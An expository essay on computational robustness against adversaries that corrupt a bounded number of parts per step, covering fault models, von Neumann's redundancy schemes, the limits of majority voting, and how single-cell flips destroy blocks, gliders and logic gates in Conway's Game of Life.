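# Robustness against an adversary with bounded power per step, and why it takes a working construction to show it

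## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In the theory of computation, a system is robust if it keeps doing its job whatever an adversary does to it within stated limits. The adversary stands for the worst interference those limits permit, so a guarantee against it also covers accidents within them. Most of the theory comes from the study of fault-tolerant computation, which began with John von Neumann's work on circuits with unreliable gates. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) sets out the usual procedure in this field, which is to choose a class of machines, specify which faults can occur, and build a machine of that class that carries out essentially the same task as a fault-free one, with some loss of performance.

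In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what happens to error correction when an adversary corrupts the correcting algorithm as well as the data. Running several copies and taking a vote does not solve the problem, because the adversary can attack the vote. A commenter suggested replacing the Turing machine, which does all its work at one point, with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid acts at once. This led to the conjecture that Life might allow a robustness against adversaries that Turing machines do not. The person who proposed this acknowledged that demonstrating it would take a construction that is actually robust, which seemed difficult.

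Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter with experience of high-reliability design advised first deciding what the system must do and what the adversary can do, since nothing works against an unbounded adversary. Both have to be specified before any construction, because a construction can only be robust against a particular adversary.

### Circuits, Turing machines and cellular automata

In a combinational circuit, signals run through gates and wires from inputs to outputs without looping back, and each gate acts once in a computation. A Turing machine has a long tape of cells and a head that observes one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table takes the machine's current state and the symbol under the head and gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head stays put or moves one cell left or right.

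A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells. Each has a small set of possible states, and all cells update together by one rule. If w₁, …, w_k are the cells that cell v depends on, and φ is the rule, then

x_v(t+1) = φ(x_w₁(t), …, x_w_k(t)).

The Game of Life runs on an infinite two-dimensional grid of cells, each in state 0 or 1. A cell in state 0 becomes 1 if exactly three of its eight neighbours are 1, and a cell in state 1 stays 1 if two or three of its neighbours are 1.

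The Game of Life can simulate any Turing machine from a suitable starting pattern, and a Turing machine can simulate Life, so the two can compute the same functions. Robustness does not carry over in the same way, because faults strike the cells of the actual machine, and one wrong cell there may corrupt much of the simulated machine. Çapuni and Gács ran into this problem when they considered having a Turing machine simulate a reliable cellular automaton by sweeping its head back and forth over the tape. They found no simple way to guarantee that the head would keep sweeping correctly when it was itself subject to faults.

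The machines nevertheless differ in a way that favours the intuition in the thread. A Turing machine leaves most of its data unattended most of the time, whereas every cell in a cellular automaton can take part in the repair at every step. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, consider the Turing machine unsuitable for studying fault tolerance because one head cannot keep up if every tape cell can fail at a constant rate. But this argument concerns damage to a constant fraction of the memory, and does not directly cover an adversary who may damage one cell per step. It also shows only that a parallel machine could have the needed powers of repair, not that Life has them.

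### What the adversary may do

A fault is an event at one place and time that lets a part deviate from its rule. An error is a value that differs from what it would be in a run without faults. A gate that works perfectly but receives a wrong input passes on an error without having a fault, and much of the difficulty in this subject is stopping errors from spreading this way. Pippenger and McCann use "failure" for when the part actually misbehaves, so a fault only makes misbehavior possible, while Çapuni and Gács count actual deviations as faults. The difference is harmless if the reader knows which usage is meant.

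An adversary model first specifies what the adversary knows. Abraham's *The power of the adversary*, a guide to the models used for computer networks, distinguishes an adversary who sees every message and the internal state of every party from one who sees only inside corrupted parties. The model also specifies whether the adversary is static, picking its targets before the run, or adaptive, picking them during it. Abraham notes that this distinction makes no difference if the system is deterministic, because the adversary can work out the run beforehand.

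When the system or its data are random, an adversary can gain a lot from seeing the random outcomes before it acts. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2025) studies adversaries that corrupt a statistical sample. In one example, the data come uniformly from an unknown subset of m possible values, the task is to estimate the size of the subset, and the adversary may delete some of the data. If the adversary must choose its deletions before the sample is drawn, about √m data points suffice, up to logarithmic factors, but if it sees the sample first, any algorithm needs about m. The paper's main theorem limits such gaps. It shows that an algorithm that withstands an adversary that cannot see the sample can also withstand one that can, provided that the algorithm collects a polynomially larger sample and works on a random part of it. The theorem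 concerns a single corruption of a data set, so it does not cover a machine under attack at every step.

The model must also specify where the adversary can strike. Every model puts some part out of the adversary's reach: the rule in a cellular automaton, the table in a Turing machine, and usually the wiring in a circuit. In his lectures *Reliably computing cellular automata*, Gács (2012) counts uniformity as an advantage of cellular automata because it avoids the assumption, made for von Neumann's circuits, that some complex hardware is immune to errors. This bears directly on Ngo's question, because the adversary can attack a program stored as a pattern in the cells but not one built into the rule. Çapuni and Gács wire their error-correcting program into the machine's table, where faults cannot alter it. A Life player cannot do the same, because the rule of Life is fixed and any program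 has to be a pattern in the cells.

A claim of robustness must also specify how badly a corrupted part can behave, which determines the values the adversary can choose. Abraham lists four degrees, each including the one before: the part follows its instructions but leaks what it sees, stops for good, drops messages, or does anything at all. Researchers call the last Byzantine corruption. If a part has only two possible outputs, only one is wrong, so the adversary chooses only whether to use it.

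An adversary's budget can limit the total number of faults or the number per step. In a memory of 10,000 cells, an adversary with a total budget of 100 faults can directly damage at most 100 cells, however long the run, and a designer may be able to protect the data by storing it with enough redundancy at the start. An adversary with a budget of one fault per step can strike every cell once in 10,000 steps, so redundancy by itself only postpones the loss. The system has to repair itself, and the repair has to work under the same attack. In networks, the corresponding distinction is between a fixed adversary, who corrupts up to f parties and never releases them, and a mobile adversary, who controls at most f parties at any time but can eventually corrupt every party.

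Blanc and Valiant specify place, value and budget with a single cost function. It assigns a cost ρ(x, y) to changing a data point x into y, and the average cost over the sample must not exceed 1. A change with infinite cost is not allowed. If every change costs 1/η, the adversary can alter at most a fraction η of the points. To model an adversary who can falsify labels but not inputs, one keeps the cost of changing a label at 1/η and makes the cost of changing an input infinite.

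Damage can be transient or permanent. After a transient fault the part works normally again, although the wrong value may remain in its state. Pippenger and McCann also treat manufacturing faults, which put a cell under the adversary's control permanently. If transient faults occur at rate α and manufacturing faults at rate β, the adversary controls a given cell at a given moment with probability 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β). This probability doesn't distinguish transient from permanent faults, and the difference can determine whether a system is robust. Pippenger and McCann report a proof by McCann that Toom's rule, a voting rule on the plane that withstands rare transient faults, fails when there are also permanent faults, however rare.

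Limits can also apply to the adversary's own resources. Modern cryptography assumes an adversary with bounded computing power. Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025), in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, limit its memory instead. A streaming algorithm reads a sequence of updates too long to store and keeps a running estimate of some quantity. The adversary chooses each update, and in the standard model it remembers the whole exchange, though the algorithm can't. One central problem is to estimate the sum of the squared frequencies of items that are added and removed. For a stream of length m, the best known algorithms need space of about m^0.4 against an adversary with full memory, but logarithmic space is enough when the stream doesn't depend on the algorithm's answers.

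Ben-Eliezer and colleagues let the adversary see only the latest estimate and give it k bits of lasting memory. The algorithm then again needs space polylogarithmic in m, times a factor of 2^k. The factor arises because the k bits can be in at most 2^k states and the algorithm, after rounding, outputs only a few different estimates. The adversary can therefore only switch among a limited number of streams that it could have prepared in advance. This protection is limited, because the factor already reaches m when the adversary has log₂ m bits of memory. Whether the factor can be made polynomial in k remains open.

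### Three fault models

Three combinations of these choices recur in the theory. One is random faults, where each part fails at each step with a small probability ε, independently of the others. A failing part with two possible outputs gives the wrong one.

In the model with random places and chosen values, faults still occur at random places and times, but an adversary decides what happens there. Pippenger and McCann let this adversary know all the inputs and the positions of all faults, including future ones. It may also let a faulty part work correctly.

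Under chosen faults, the adversary picks both the places and the values, within its budget per step. Gács formalizes this for cellular automata using a set E of places and times. A history of the automaton is a perturbed trajectory with fault set E if it follows the rule at every point outside E; inside E it can take any values. The automaton is robust if all its perturbed trajectories behave well for every E within the budget, for instance at most one point of E per time step.

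Pippenger and McCann argue for including an adversary even when faults occur at random, because purely random faults can help a computation. Such faults supply free random bits, and randomized algorithms sometimes beat the best known deterministic ones. A circuit that gained from its own faults would be interesting, but it would not be an example of fault tolerance. An adversary can prevent this by withholding any fault that would be useful.

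Their second reason is technical. Impossibility results for random faults carry over because the adversary can turn every fault into a failure. Positive results can also become easier. A designer may want to replace one gate with a small circuit of other gates, whose chance of error will usually depend on its inputs. The random model requires a gate to fail with one fixed probability, so the circuit does not count as a gate in that model, but it does if ε is only an upper bound. Lastly, real components do not fail with exactly equal probabilities or in complete independence, and a proof that allows for an adversary offers some protection against this.

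The same wish for insurance explains the form in which much of the theory states its assumption about random faults. Let N be the random set of places and times at which faults occur. Çapuni and Gács call N ε-bounded if, for every finite set A of places and times,

P(A ⊆ N) ≤ ε^|A|,

where |A| is the number of points in A. With ε = 0.01, any three particular points are all faulty with probability at most one in a million. Independent faults at rate ε meet the condition with equality, but it does not demand independence. It only forbids faults to coincide more often than independent ones would. A power cut that hits all cells at once with probability 0.001 violates it for ε = 0.001: each single cell fails rarely enough, but two given cells fail together with probability 0.001, where the bound permits one in a million.

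The bound is popular because it fits a standard form of proof. Suppose that a wrong output at a given place requires a pattern of r faults at specific points, and that there are at most C^r such patterns. The probability that any of them occurs is at most (Cε)^r, which shrinks exponentially with r when ε is below 1/C. The remaining combinatorial step is to show that serious damage needs many faults and that not too many patterns can cause it. Researchers in quantum computing call the same condition local-stochastic noise. *Local Quantum Fault Tolerance Without Expansion* (2026) contains an argument of this kind, in which the number of possible explanations for a large error grows exponentially with their size while the probability of each falls faster.

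No theorem with this hypothesis applies to chosen faults, because an adversary who is certain to strike a given cell at a given time makes the left side equal to 1 for that point. In a grid of a million cells with independent faults at rate 0.001, about a thousand cells fail at every step, but all nine cells of a given 3 × 3 block fail together with probability 10⁻²⁷. Even with a million positions for the block, the expected wait to see this is around 10²¹ steps. An adversary with a budget of nine faults per step can do it immediately and repeat it at every step. Because random faults can be far more numerous but chosen faults can be far better placed, a proof for one model does not give a proof for the other.

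### The claim and its quantifiers

Let 𝓑 be the set of adversaries that the model allows, and f the function that the system should compute. The claim that robustness is possible then has this form:

There is a system S such that, for every adversary B in 𝓑 and every input x, S under attack by B outputs f(x).

If the process is random, "outputs f(x)" becomes "outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ". The claim must also specify how the output is read. If the answer is stored in one cell, an adversary with one fault per step can corrupt that cell as it is read, however the rest of the machine is designed. Either the answer must be spread over many cells, with a decoder that the adversary cannot affect, or the claim must allow some chance of error.

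The strength of a robustness claim depends heavily on the order of its quantifiers. In Pippenger and McCann's statement of von Neumann's theorem, for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that for every circuit there is another that does the same computation with error probability at most δ, even if each of its gates fails independently with probability ε. Because ε is chosen before the circuit, the same gate failure rate works for circuits of every size. If ε could depend on the circuit, the theorem would be nearly trivial. A circuit with n gates has no failures with probability at least 1 − nε, so one could leave it unchanged and set ε = δ/n. For a million gates and δ = 0.01, this means one failure per hundred million uses of a gate, and a larger circuit would need even better gates.

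A claim that a system S is robust covers every allowed adversary, so a single successful attack refutes it, even if that attack is unlikely or atypical. The attack refutes the claim only for S. Showing that no system in some class is robust requires an attack on each member, which in practice means a general proof. The LessWrong conjecture says that Life allows robustness and Turing machines do not. One construction with a proof would establish the first part, but the second is a claim about all Turing machines, so no number of broken examples would be enough. The comparison also needs comparable adversaries, and it matters a great deal whether the Turing machine's adversary can strike anywhere on the tape or only at the head.

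Failed attacks are much weaker evidence than successful ones. An adversary who may flip one of 100 cells, or none, at each of 100 steps has 101¹⁰⁰ possible attacks, more than 10²⁰⁰, so a million failures leave almost all of them untried. Testing works to a degree for random faults, because a tester can sample faults from the same distribution and estimate how often the system fails. Faults chosen by an adversary have no such distribution to sample from. Blanc and Valiant write the adversary's success as a supremum over all allowed corruptions, so each attempted attack gives only a lower bound on it, and an upper bound requires an argument that also covers the untried attacks.

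Such an argument can take several forms. For a small deterministic system, a computer can track every configuration the adversary could have produced so far. This is feasible for 20 two-state cells, which have about a million configurations, but not for 100, which have about 10³⁰. Sometimes a proof identifies the worst attack. Pippenger and McCann describe a case in which all cells start at 0 and the automaton's rule is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the result from 1 to 0. An adversary who wants a certain cell to be 1 can then do no better than force a 1 at every opportunity, so an automaton that survives this attack survives all the others. This argument does not apply to Life, whose rule is not monotone, since a fourth live neighbour kills a cell that three would have kept alive.

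A claim of robustness has to specify the adversary's budget 𝓑. No system is robust against an adversary that can rewrite every cell at every step, and every working system is robust against one that can do nothing. If the budget is left open, a defender can dismiss any successful attack as too strong, and a critic can dismiss any failed attack as too weak. A reply in the LessWrong thread proposed an adversary for Life that makes a single cell do the opposite of what the rule prescribes once every second. If we also specify how many steps Life takes per second and what counts as the output, there is a definite answer to whether any pattern computes correctly under every such sequence of flips.

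## Repetition and majority voting

A common way to protect a computation is to run three copies of it and pass their answers to a voter, a component that outputs whatever value at least two of the copies give. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1% this is about 0.03%. This assumes that the voter never fails. If the voter also fails 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy with no voter. Triplication is therefore worthwhile only when the voter is much more reliable than the copies. In practice it often is, because a voter needs only a few gates while each copy may need thousands, so random faults seldom hit the voter.

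As Ngo objected, an adversary who chooses where faults occur will corrupt the voter, however many copies feed into it. Tripling the voter gives three answers, which something still has to combine. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) pointed out that random faults set a similar limit. Every output wire comes from one last gate, so its signal cannot be more reliable than that gate. He avoided this limit by no longer delivering the answer on a single wire.

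### Removing the voter

Suppose nine cells each store a copy of the same logical bit, say 0. At every step, each cell reads all nine and takes the majority value, and then the adversary flips up to four cells of its choice. At most four cells now hold a 1, so at the next step every cell finds a majority of 0s, and all nine hold 0 again before the adversary next acts. The same argument applies at every later step, so the memory lasts forever, whichever cells the adversary targets and even if it knows everything about the system.

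If the adversary flips five cells in one step, the memory fails. Five cells then hold a 1, so at the next step all nine become 1, and the rule preserves this wrong value even if the adversary stops. In general, n cells (n odd) withstand up to (n − 1)/2 chosen flips per step.

Every cell reads all the cells, including itself, so nine cells need 81 connections and 1,001 cells need about a million. The model also treats a majority of nine as a single operation, whereas real circuits have to build it from gates with two or three inputs. A simpler circuit that votes in three groups of three and then votes on the three results withstands only three flips, because four wrong cells, two in each of two groups, are enough to decide the vote.

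An exact majority takes more gates and more time. Suppose every cell has its own voting circuit, and a vote takes d steps. A fault inside one of these circuits can spoil only that cell's value, but the adversary can cause d steps' worth of faults during each vote. The guarantee holds as long as d times the number of faults allowed per step is at most four, so if d is 5, it does not cover even one fault per step.

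Random faults make large votes difficult for a different reason. Combining 1,001 inputs into one output takes at least 500 three-input gates. If each gate fails 1% of the time, about five fail in every vote, and some of those will be close to the output. Von Neumann found a way to get the effect of a large vote from three-input gates.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the lectures, published in 1956, von Neumann assumed that gates suffer random faults at rate ε. His example without protection was a memory made of one gate that feeds its output back to itself. After s steps, it holds the right value with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. For ε = 1%, this is about 57% after 100 steps, only slightly better than chance.

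His first remedy was to triplicate at every stage. If three copies of a signal are each wrong with probability η, independently, and a faulty majority gate combines them, the output is wrong with probability

f(η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When ε is below 1/6, repeating this step brings any error rate under one half down to about ε + 3ε². When ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to one half instead. A circuit must also compute, however, and a gate that computes has inputs that may legitimately differ, so they cannot correct each other. Its output can be wrong with probability as high as ε + 3η. Von Neumann alternated the two kinds of step and required that the error rate after one round be no higher than before it:

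ε + 3f(η) ≤ η.

Some η below one half satisfies this condition if ε is less than about 0.73%. The condition concerns a single round, and any number of rounds can follow, so the same bound on ε works for circuits of every size. This part of the lectures is a complete proof for circuits without loops. However, each further layer needs three copies of everything before it, so a circuit 160 layers deep would need about 3¹⁶⁰ gates, or 2 × 10⁷⁶.

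The increase in computing time is much smaller. Pippenger (1986) calculated it in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. With three-input minority gates that fail at most 1.6% of the time, adding one correcting step per computing step roughly doubles the depth and keeps the final answer right with probability above 95%.

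The limit of 1/6 applies to majority gates with three inputs, and gates with more inputs can tolerate higher fault rates. Pippenger and McCann asked how many neighbours each cell must read for an automaton to remember a bit when the fault rate is ½ − ξ, just below the rate at which cells become useless. The number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ξ², which is 10,000 at a fault rate of 49%. Majority voting on a suitable tree-like grid achieves this growth up to a factor of log(1/ξ), even when an adversary chooses what faulty cells do.

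Von Neumann's second design avoids the explosive growth in gates. It replaces every wire of the original circuit with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. In his worked example, a bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, as 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise.

Each gate becomes N gates in parallel. The first gate reads the first wire of each input bundle and drives the first wire of the output bundle, the second gate does the same with the second wires, and so on. A faulty gate therefore spoils only one output wire, but errors from different bundles can add up. If a NAND gate should receive two 1s, and each input bundle has 5% of its wires wrong at different positions, then 10% of the output wires are wrong even if no gate fails. After a few such gates, the bundle's bit would be unreadable.

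A restoring stage therefore follows each computing stage. When built from majority gates, it splits each wire into three, shuffles the 3N wires by a fixed permutation, and feeds them in groups of three to N gates, whose outputs form the new bundle. If a fraction α of the wires is wrong and the errors are randomly distributed, the fraction wrong afterwards is about 3α² − 2α³. One pass reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and a second reduces it to 0.23%. The restoring gates also fail, which keeps the error rate from falling below about ε. However, no gate needs the whole bundle as input, and one faulty gate cannot ruin the bundle.

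Von Neumann worked out detailed numbers for a version built entirely from NAND gates, in which two layers of NANDs do the restoring. It works for ε below about 1.07%. At ε = 0.5%, the chance that one bundled operation malfunctions is about 3 in 100 for bundles of 1,000 wires, a few in 10¹⁰ for 10,000 wires, and less than 1 in 10¹⁸ for 20,000. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours. Running that long between errors would require bundles of about 14,000 wires. He thought this impractical for the technology of the time, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

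The required bundle size N grows slowly with the size of the circuit because the chance of a malfunction falls exponentially with N. If a circuit performs m operations and the acceptable error for the whole computation is δ, each operation can have a failure probability of about δ/m. N therefore needs to grow only in proportion to log(m/δ), and the gates don't need to be more reliable in a larger circuit.

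### A wiring that exists and a wiring one can write down

The formula for the restoring stage assumes that errors are spread randomly among the wires, and the permutation keeps them that way. If the wires instead stayed in fixed groups of three, with three majority gates reading each group, the formula would hold for the first vote. After that, the wires within each group would agree, apart from new faults, so further votes could not correct a group that had the wrong value. Over time more groups would become wrong, and the bundle would lose its bit.

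Von Neumann did not prove that any particular permutation avoids this. He called it "intuitively plausible that most 'complicated' permutations will be suited" to the task. Later in the lectures he acknowledged that he had sidestepped the problem, and restated it as a precise mathematical question. He also guessed at a permutation that would work, which numbers the wires in binary and sends each wire to the position found by moving the last digit of its number to the front. His statistical analysis of bundles was a sketch that reported some calculations without carrying them out.

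Pippenger describes von Neumann's case for logarithmic overhead as heuristic and credits Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov with proving it in 1977. Gacs (1989) explains in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* that their restoring unit consists of layers of majority gates, each with three randomly selected inputs. He says such a unit is typically required to have fewer than 10% of its outgoing wires wrong when fewer than 30% of its incoming wires are wrong, even though its own gates fail 1% of the time. By the formula for f, three layers are enough because they reduce the error rate from 30% to about 22%, then 13%, then 6%.

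The designer selects the wiring at random once, when drawing up the circuit, and it then stays fixed. Random selection can be used to prove that a good wiring exists, even when an adversary chooses the faults. Suppose 1,000 cells store one bit, and each takes the majority of nine inputs instead of all 1,000. The designer wants a wiring in which any ten wrong cells cause at most four cells to compute the wrong value at the next step.

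Suppose each cell's nine inputs are chosen at random, with repeats allowed. For a given set of ten wrong cells, the chance that a given cell has at least five wrong inputs is at most 126 × (0.01)⁵, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that this happens to all of five given cells is then at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten wrong cells and 8 × 10¹² ways to choose the five cells with wrong majorities. Multiplying these two counts by the probability gives an average of fewer than 0.001 such failures per random wiring, so more than 99.9% of wirings contain none.

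With this wiring, the memory withstands six chosen faults per step indefinitely. Ten wrong cells lead to at most four wrong values, and six new faults bring the total back to at most ten. The design treats a nine-input majority as a single operation. It tolerates far fewer faults than the 499 per step that full wiring would allow, but it needs only 9,000 connections instead of a million.

This argument proves that a robust system exists without identifying one. A designer who draws a wiring at random will almost certainly get a good one, but confirming it by trying every set of ten wrong cells would take 2.6 × 10²³ trials. An explicit construction removes this uncertainty by giving a rule for the wiring and a proof that the rule works. Nicholas Pippenger supplied one for von Neumann's scheme in 1985, eight years after the scheme was proved to work and 33 years after von Neumann proposed a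 plausible wiring. *Reliable Computations Based on Locally Decodable Codes* (Romashchenko, 2005) describes Pippenger's result as an effective transformation, a practical procedure that turns any ordinary circuit into a fault-tolerant one with only logarithmic growth in the number of gates.

Romashchenko's own paper leaves a gap between proving that a circuit exists and constructing it efficiently. It studies circuits whose inputs and outputs stay encoded, with wiring patterns he calls mixers. If a small fixed chance of failure is acceptable, an efficient algorithm can produce the whole circuit. If the chance of failure has to shrink exponentially with the number of processors in the original circuit, the proof needs a larger mixer. He showed that one exists, "though we have no effective algorithm to construct it". The resulting circuit is only polynomially larger than the original, but his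 method of finding it takes exponential time.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov also claimed that some functions cannot be computed reliably without logarithmic overhead. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found two questionable arguments in the published proof and no obvious way to repair them. They gave a new proof for the same function, parity, which changes whenever any one of its n input bits changes. Their proof attributes part of each gate's failure to its input wires, each of which is wrong with some probability δ. If an input bit enters the circuit on m wires, all m are wrong with probability δ^m, and the circuit then cannot recover that bit. Among n bits, this happens about nδ^m times on average. To keep this number small, m must grow in proportion to log n.

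The logarithmic factor is a worst case. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that, in a certain sense, "almost all" Boolean functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy.

### What repetition cannot withstand

All these schemes give each logical bit its own set of copies, which is a weakness if the adversary can choose which copies to corrupt. Suppose a memory stores 100 logical bits 1,000 times each, for a total of 100,000 physical bits. If random faults corrupt 1% of the copies, about 1,000 are wrong, or around ten for each logical bit. A given logical bit is lost only if at least 501 of its copies are wrong, and the probability of this is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. An adversary can destroy the same bit by flipping 501 of its copies, which is about half the number of flips that the random faults caused.

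The contrast is sharper in von Neumann's computer with 2,500 tubes. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of 14,000 wires and each tube with three layers of 14,000 gates, for a total of about 105 million gates. It is designed to work even when gates fail at random at a rate of 0.5%, which means roughly 525,000 failures each time all the gates act. But an adversary who controls fewer than one in 100,000 of the gates can cause a malfunction, because 981 wrong wires in one bundle exceed the 7% limit.

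However many copies it keeps, a repetition scheme that stores K logical bits in N physical bits cannot withstand N/K errors chosen by an adversary. The average logical bit has N/K copies, so at least one has no more than that. If the adversary flips all of that bit's copies, the memory is exactly as it would be if the bit had held the opposite value all along, so no voting rule can detect the change. Under majority voting, just over half of N/K errors are enough. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (Anshu, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) gives N/K as the limit for von Neumann's scheme and its successors.

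The limit is 1/K of the memory, regardless of the number of copies. If the memory holds a million logical bits, the adversary needs at most a millionth of the physical bits, whether each logical bit has a thousand copies or a billion. A memory based on majority voting can survive an attack on just under 1% of its cells only if it holds no more than about 50 logical bits. Only codes that store all the bits jointly, so that no logical bit has a small set of cells to itself, can avoid this limit.

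### Trying every attack

The nine-cell memory is small enough for a computer to check every configuration, even though the attack never ends. Of its 512 configurations, 256 have at most four 1s. It is enough to check that the majority rule sends each of these to all 0s, because up to four flips then produce one of the same 256.

Testing every case can sometimes replace an explanation. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and some have written "radiation-hardened" quines, which still print the original source after someone deletes any one character. How such a program works is not obvious, since the deletion may fall in the part that repairs the damage. But a program of 2,000 characters allows only 2,000 such deletions, so a sceptic can verify the claim by making each one in turn, running what is left, and checking that the output always matches the original.

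Programmers have also written quines that survive the loss of any three characters. At the same length, this means checking about 1.3 billion cases, which is laborious but feasible. The check is finite because the adversary acts only once, before the program starts, and cannot alter the interpreter.

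## Circuits in Conway's Game of Life

In the Game of Life, a computer and any machinery that repairs it are both patterns of cells that an adversary can attack. The rule brings a dead cell (state 0) to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and keeps a live cell alive if two or three are. Nobody designed this rule to correct errors, but people have built whole computers in Life. This raises the question of whether someone could build one that keeps working under attack.

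### Logic gates made of gliders

The usual signal is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four ticks, shifted one cell diagonally. In a series of articles, the programmer Nicholas Carlini used streams of gliders as wires. A pattern called a gun emits a glider every 30 ticks, and two guns placed close together produce a stream with one glider every 60 ticks. A wire carries a 1 if it has such a stream and a 0 if it is empty. A pattern called an eater removes unwanted gliders. It is a small still life, meaning a pattern that stays the same unless disturbed, and it returns to its original shape after destroying a glider that arrives on the right path.

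The gates work because two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other. In Carlini's NOT gate, a gun always fires an output stream. A second stream could block the output, but a third normally destroys the second first. An incoming signal removes every other glider from the third stream, which lets enough of the second through to stop the output, so a 1 at the input gives a 0 at the output. The AND gate works on the same principle with nine streams. When one particular input arrives alone, a few gliders escape before the output settles to the correct value, much as the voltage in a real circuit is briefly unstable while it changes.

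Each gate fills a square 270 cells wide. Carlini chose a multiple of 30 so that gliders leaving one gate would arrive in step with the next gate's guns. He first joined these gates into an adder for four-bit numbers, then rebuilt them for speed in *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life* (Carlini, 2021). In *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life* (Carlini, 2021), he built a register machine that factors 15 in a few minutes.

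According to the *Universal computer* page of LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of Life, Conway proved in 1982 that Life contains a universal computer. Paul Rendell built a Turing machine in Life in 2000. His paper *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a later version whose tape is two stacks that keep growing, as colliding gliders build new tape cells at the ends. All these machines rely on every Life cell following the rule at every tick.

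### One wrong cell per tick

Suppose the adversary from the LessWrong thread can flip one cell anywhere on the grid at every tick, after all cells update. It knows the whole pattern and can choose to wait.

The empty grid withstands this adversary forever. A lone live cell dies at the next tick for lack of neighbours, and it cannot cause a birth, which requires three live cells. The adversary therefore never has more than one live cell at a time in empty space. But storing a bit requires a second state that lasts equally well, and that state must contain live cells.

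The simplest candidate is the block, a still life with live cells at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Each has three live neighbours, so all four survive, and no dead cell has more than two, so nothing is born. If the adversary removes (1,1), the other three cells still have two live neighbours each and survive. The empty position has three live neighbours, so the block is whole again after one tick. The block survives even if the adversary removes a different cell at every tick, because each repair is complete before the next removal.

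Adding a cell is another matter. Suppose the adversary makes (2,0) live, which touches the block's side.

- At the first tick, (1,0) and (1,1) have four live neighbours and die, while (2,1) and (1,−1) have exactly three and come alive. This leaves five live cells.
- At the second tick, (0,1) and (2,1) have one live neighbour each and die, leaving (0,0), (2,0) and (1,−1).
- At the third tick, (0,0) and (2,0) die and (1,0) comes alive, so two cells remain.
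- At the fourth tick, both of these die, since each has only the other as a neighbour.

One flip has erased the block. Repeating the calculation for each cell in the 6 × 6 square centred on the block covers every flip that could matter, because a live cell further away dies without affecting anything.

| Flipped cell | Positions of this kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the block, such as (1,1) | 4 | Whole again after one tick |
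| Touching a side, such as (2,0) | 8 | Empty after four ticks |
| Touching only a corner, such as (2,2) | 4 | A boat, a still life of five cells |
| One cell away, level with the block, such as (3,0) | 8 | A beehive, a still life of six cells |
| One cell away, just past the block's edge, such as (3,−1) | 8 | Empty after five ticks |
| Corner of the 6 × 6 square, such as (3,3) | 4 | No lasting effect |

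The damaging positions add up to 28, the same total that Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) give in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*. They report that four of these flips lead to a boat and eight to a beehive. They flipped single cells in and around the nine most common patterns in Life and found at least 25 damaging flips for each. The tub, a still life of four cells, and the blinker, a row of three cells that switches direction at every tick, have 25 each. The pond, a still life of eight cells, has the most, with 52.

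### From damaged parts to wrong answers

Gliders are as fragile as blocks. In one phase, a glider has live cells at (1,0), (2,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2). If the adversary removes (2,2), three cells are left after one tick, two after the next and none after the third. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas count 32 flips, on average over the glider's phases, that destroy it or turn it into something else. This count understates the danger to a circuit, because they treat patterns as the same if they differ only in position or orientation. A flip that shifted a glider sideways would not count, although the glider might then miss its next collision.

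Removing one glider every 60 ticks turns a steady 1 on one of Carlini's wires into a 0. With one flip per tick, the adversary could hold about 60 wires at 0 at once. It cannot directly create a glider in an empty wire, but it can produce a false 1 through the gates. Forcing a NOT gate's input to 0 turns its output to 1. In the AND gate, one stream normally destroys the output stream, and removing gliders from the first stream can let a false 1 through.

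Such errors might pass once the attack stops, but damage to a gun would last. The type Carlini uses, Gosper's gun, relies on two blocks to clear debris that its moving parts leave. If one live cell is added beside either block while nothing else is interacting with it, the block disappears within four ticks, and nothing in the circuit will replace it.

The commenter who proposed the adversary thought that robust gates might be possible in Life. He thought existing circuits were already a little robust, but that one cell per tick would be too much for them. Both judgements are reasonable. Circuits can tolerate some damage. Most of their area is empty, and a stray cell there usually disappears at once. A block replaces a missing cell. If a wire loses one glider, another follows 60 ticks later. Later gliders also sometimes clear debris. In one of Carlini's standard collisions, two gliders leave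 a block, and the next glider to arrive destroys both the block and itself.

All of this depends on where the flips land and how far apart they are. A gate of 270 × 270 cells has 72,900 positions, and only 28 of them threaten a given block. If one random flip hits the gate at every tick, that block survives about 2,600 ticks on average. An adversary who chooses the position can start destroying it at the first tick. Even a circuit that recovered from any single flip could fail if recovery took 50 ticks, since the adversary could make 50 more flips in that time.

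### The search for robust patterns

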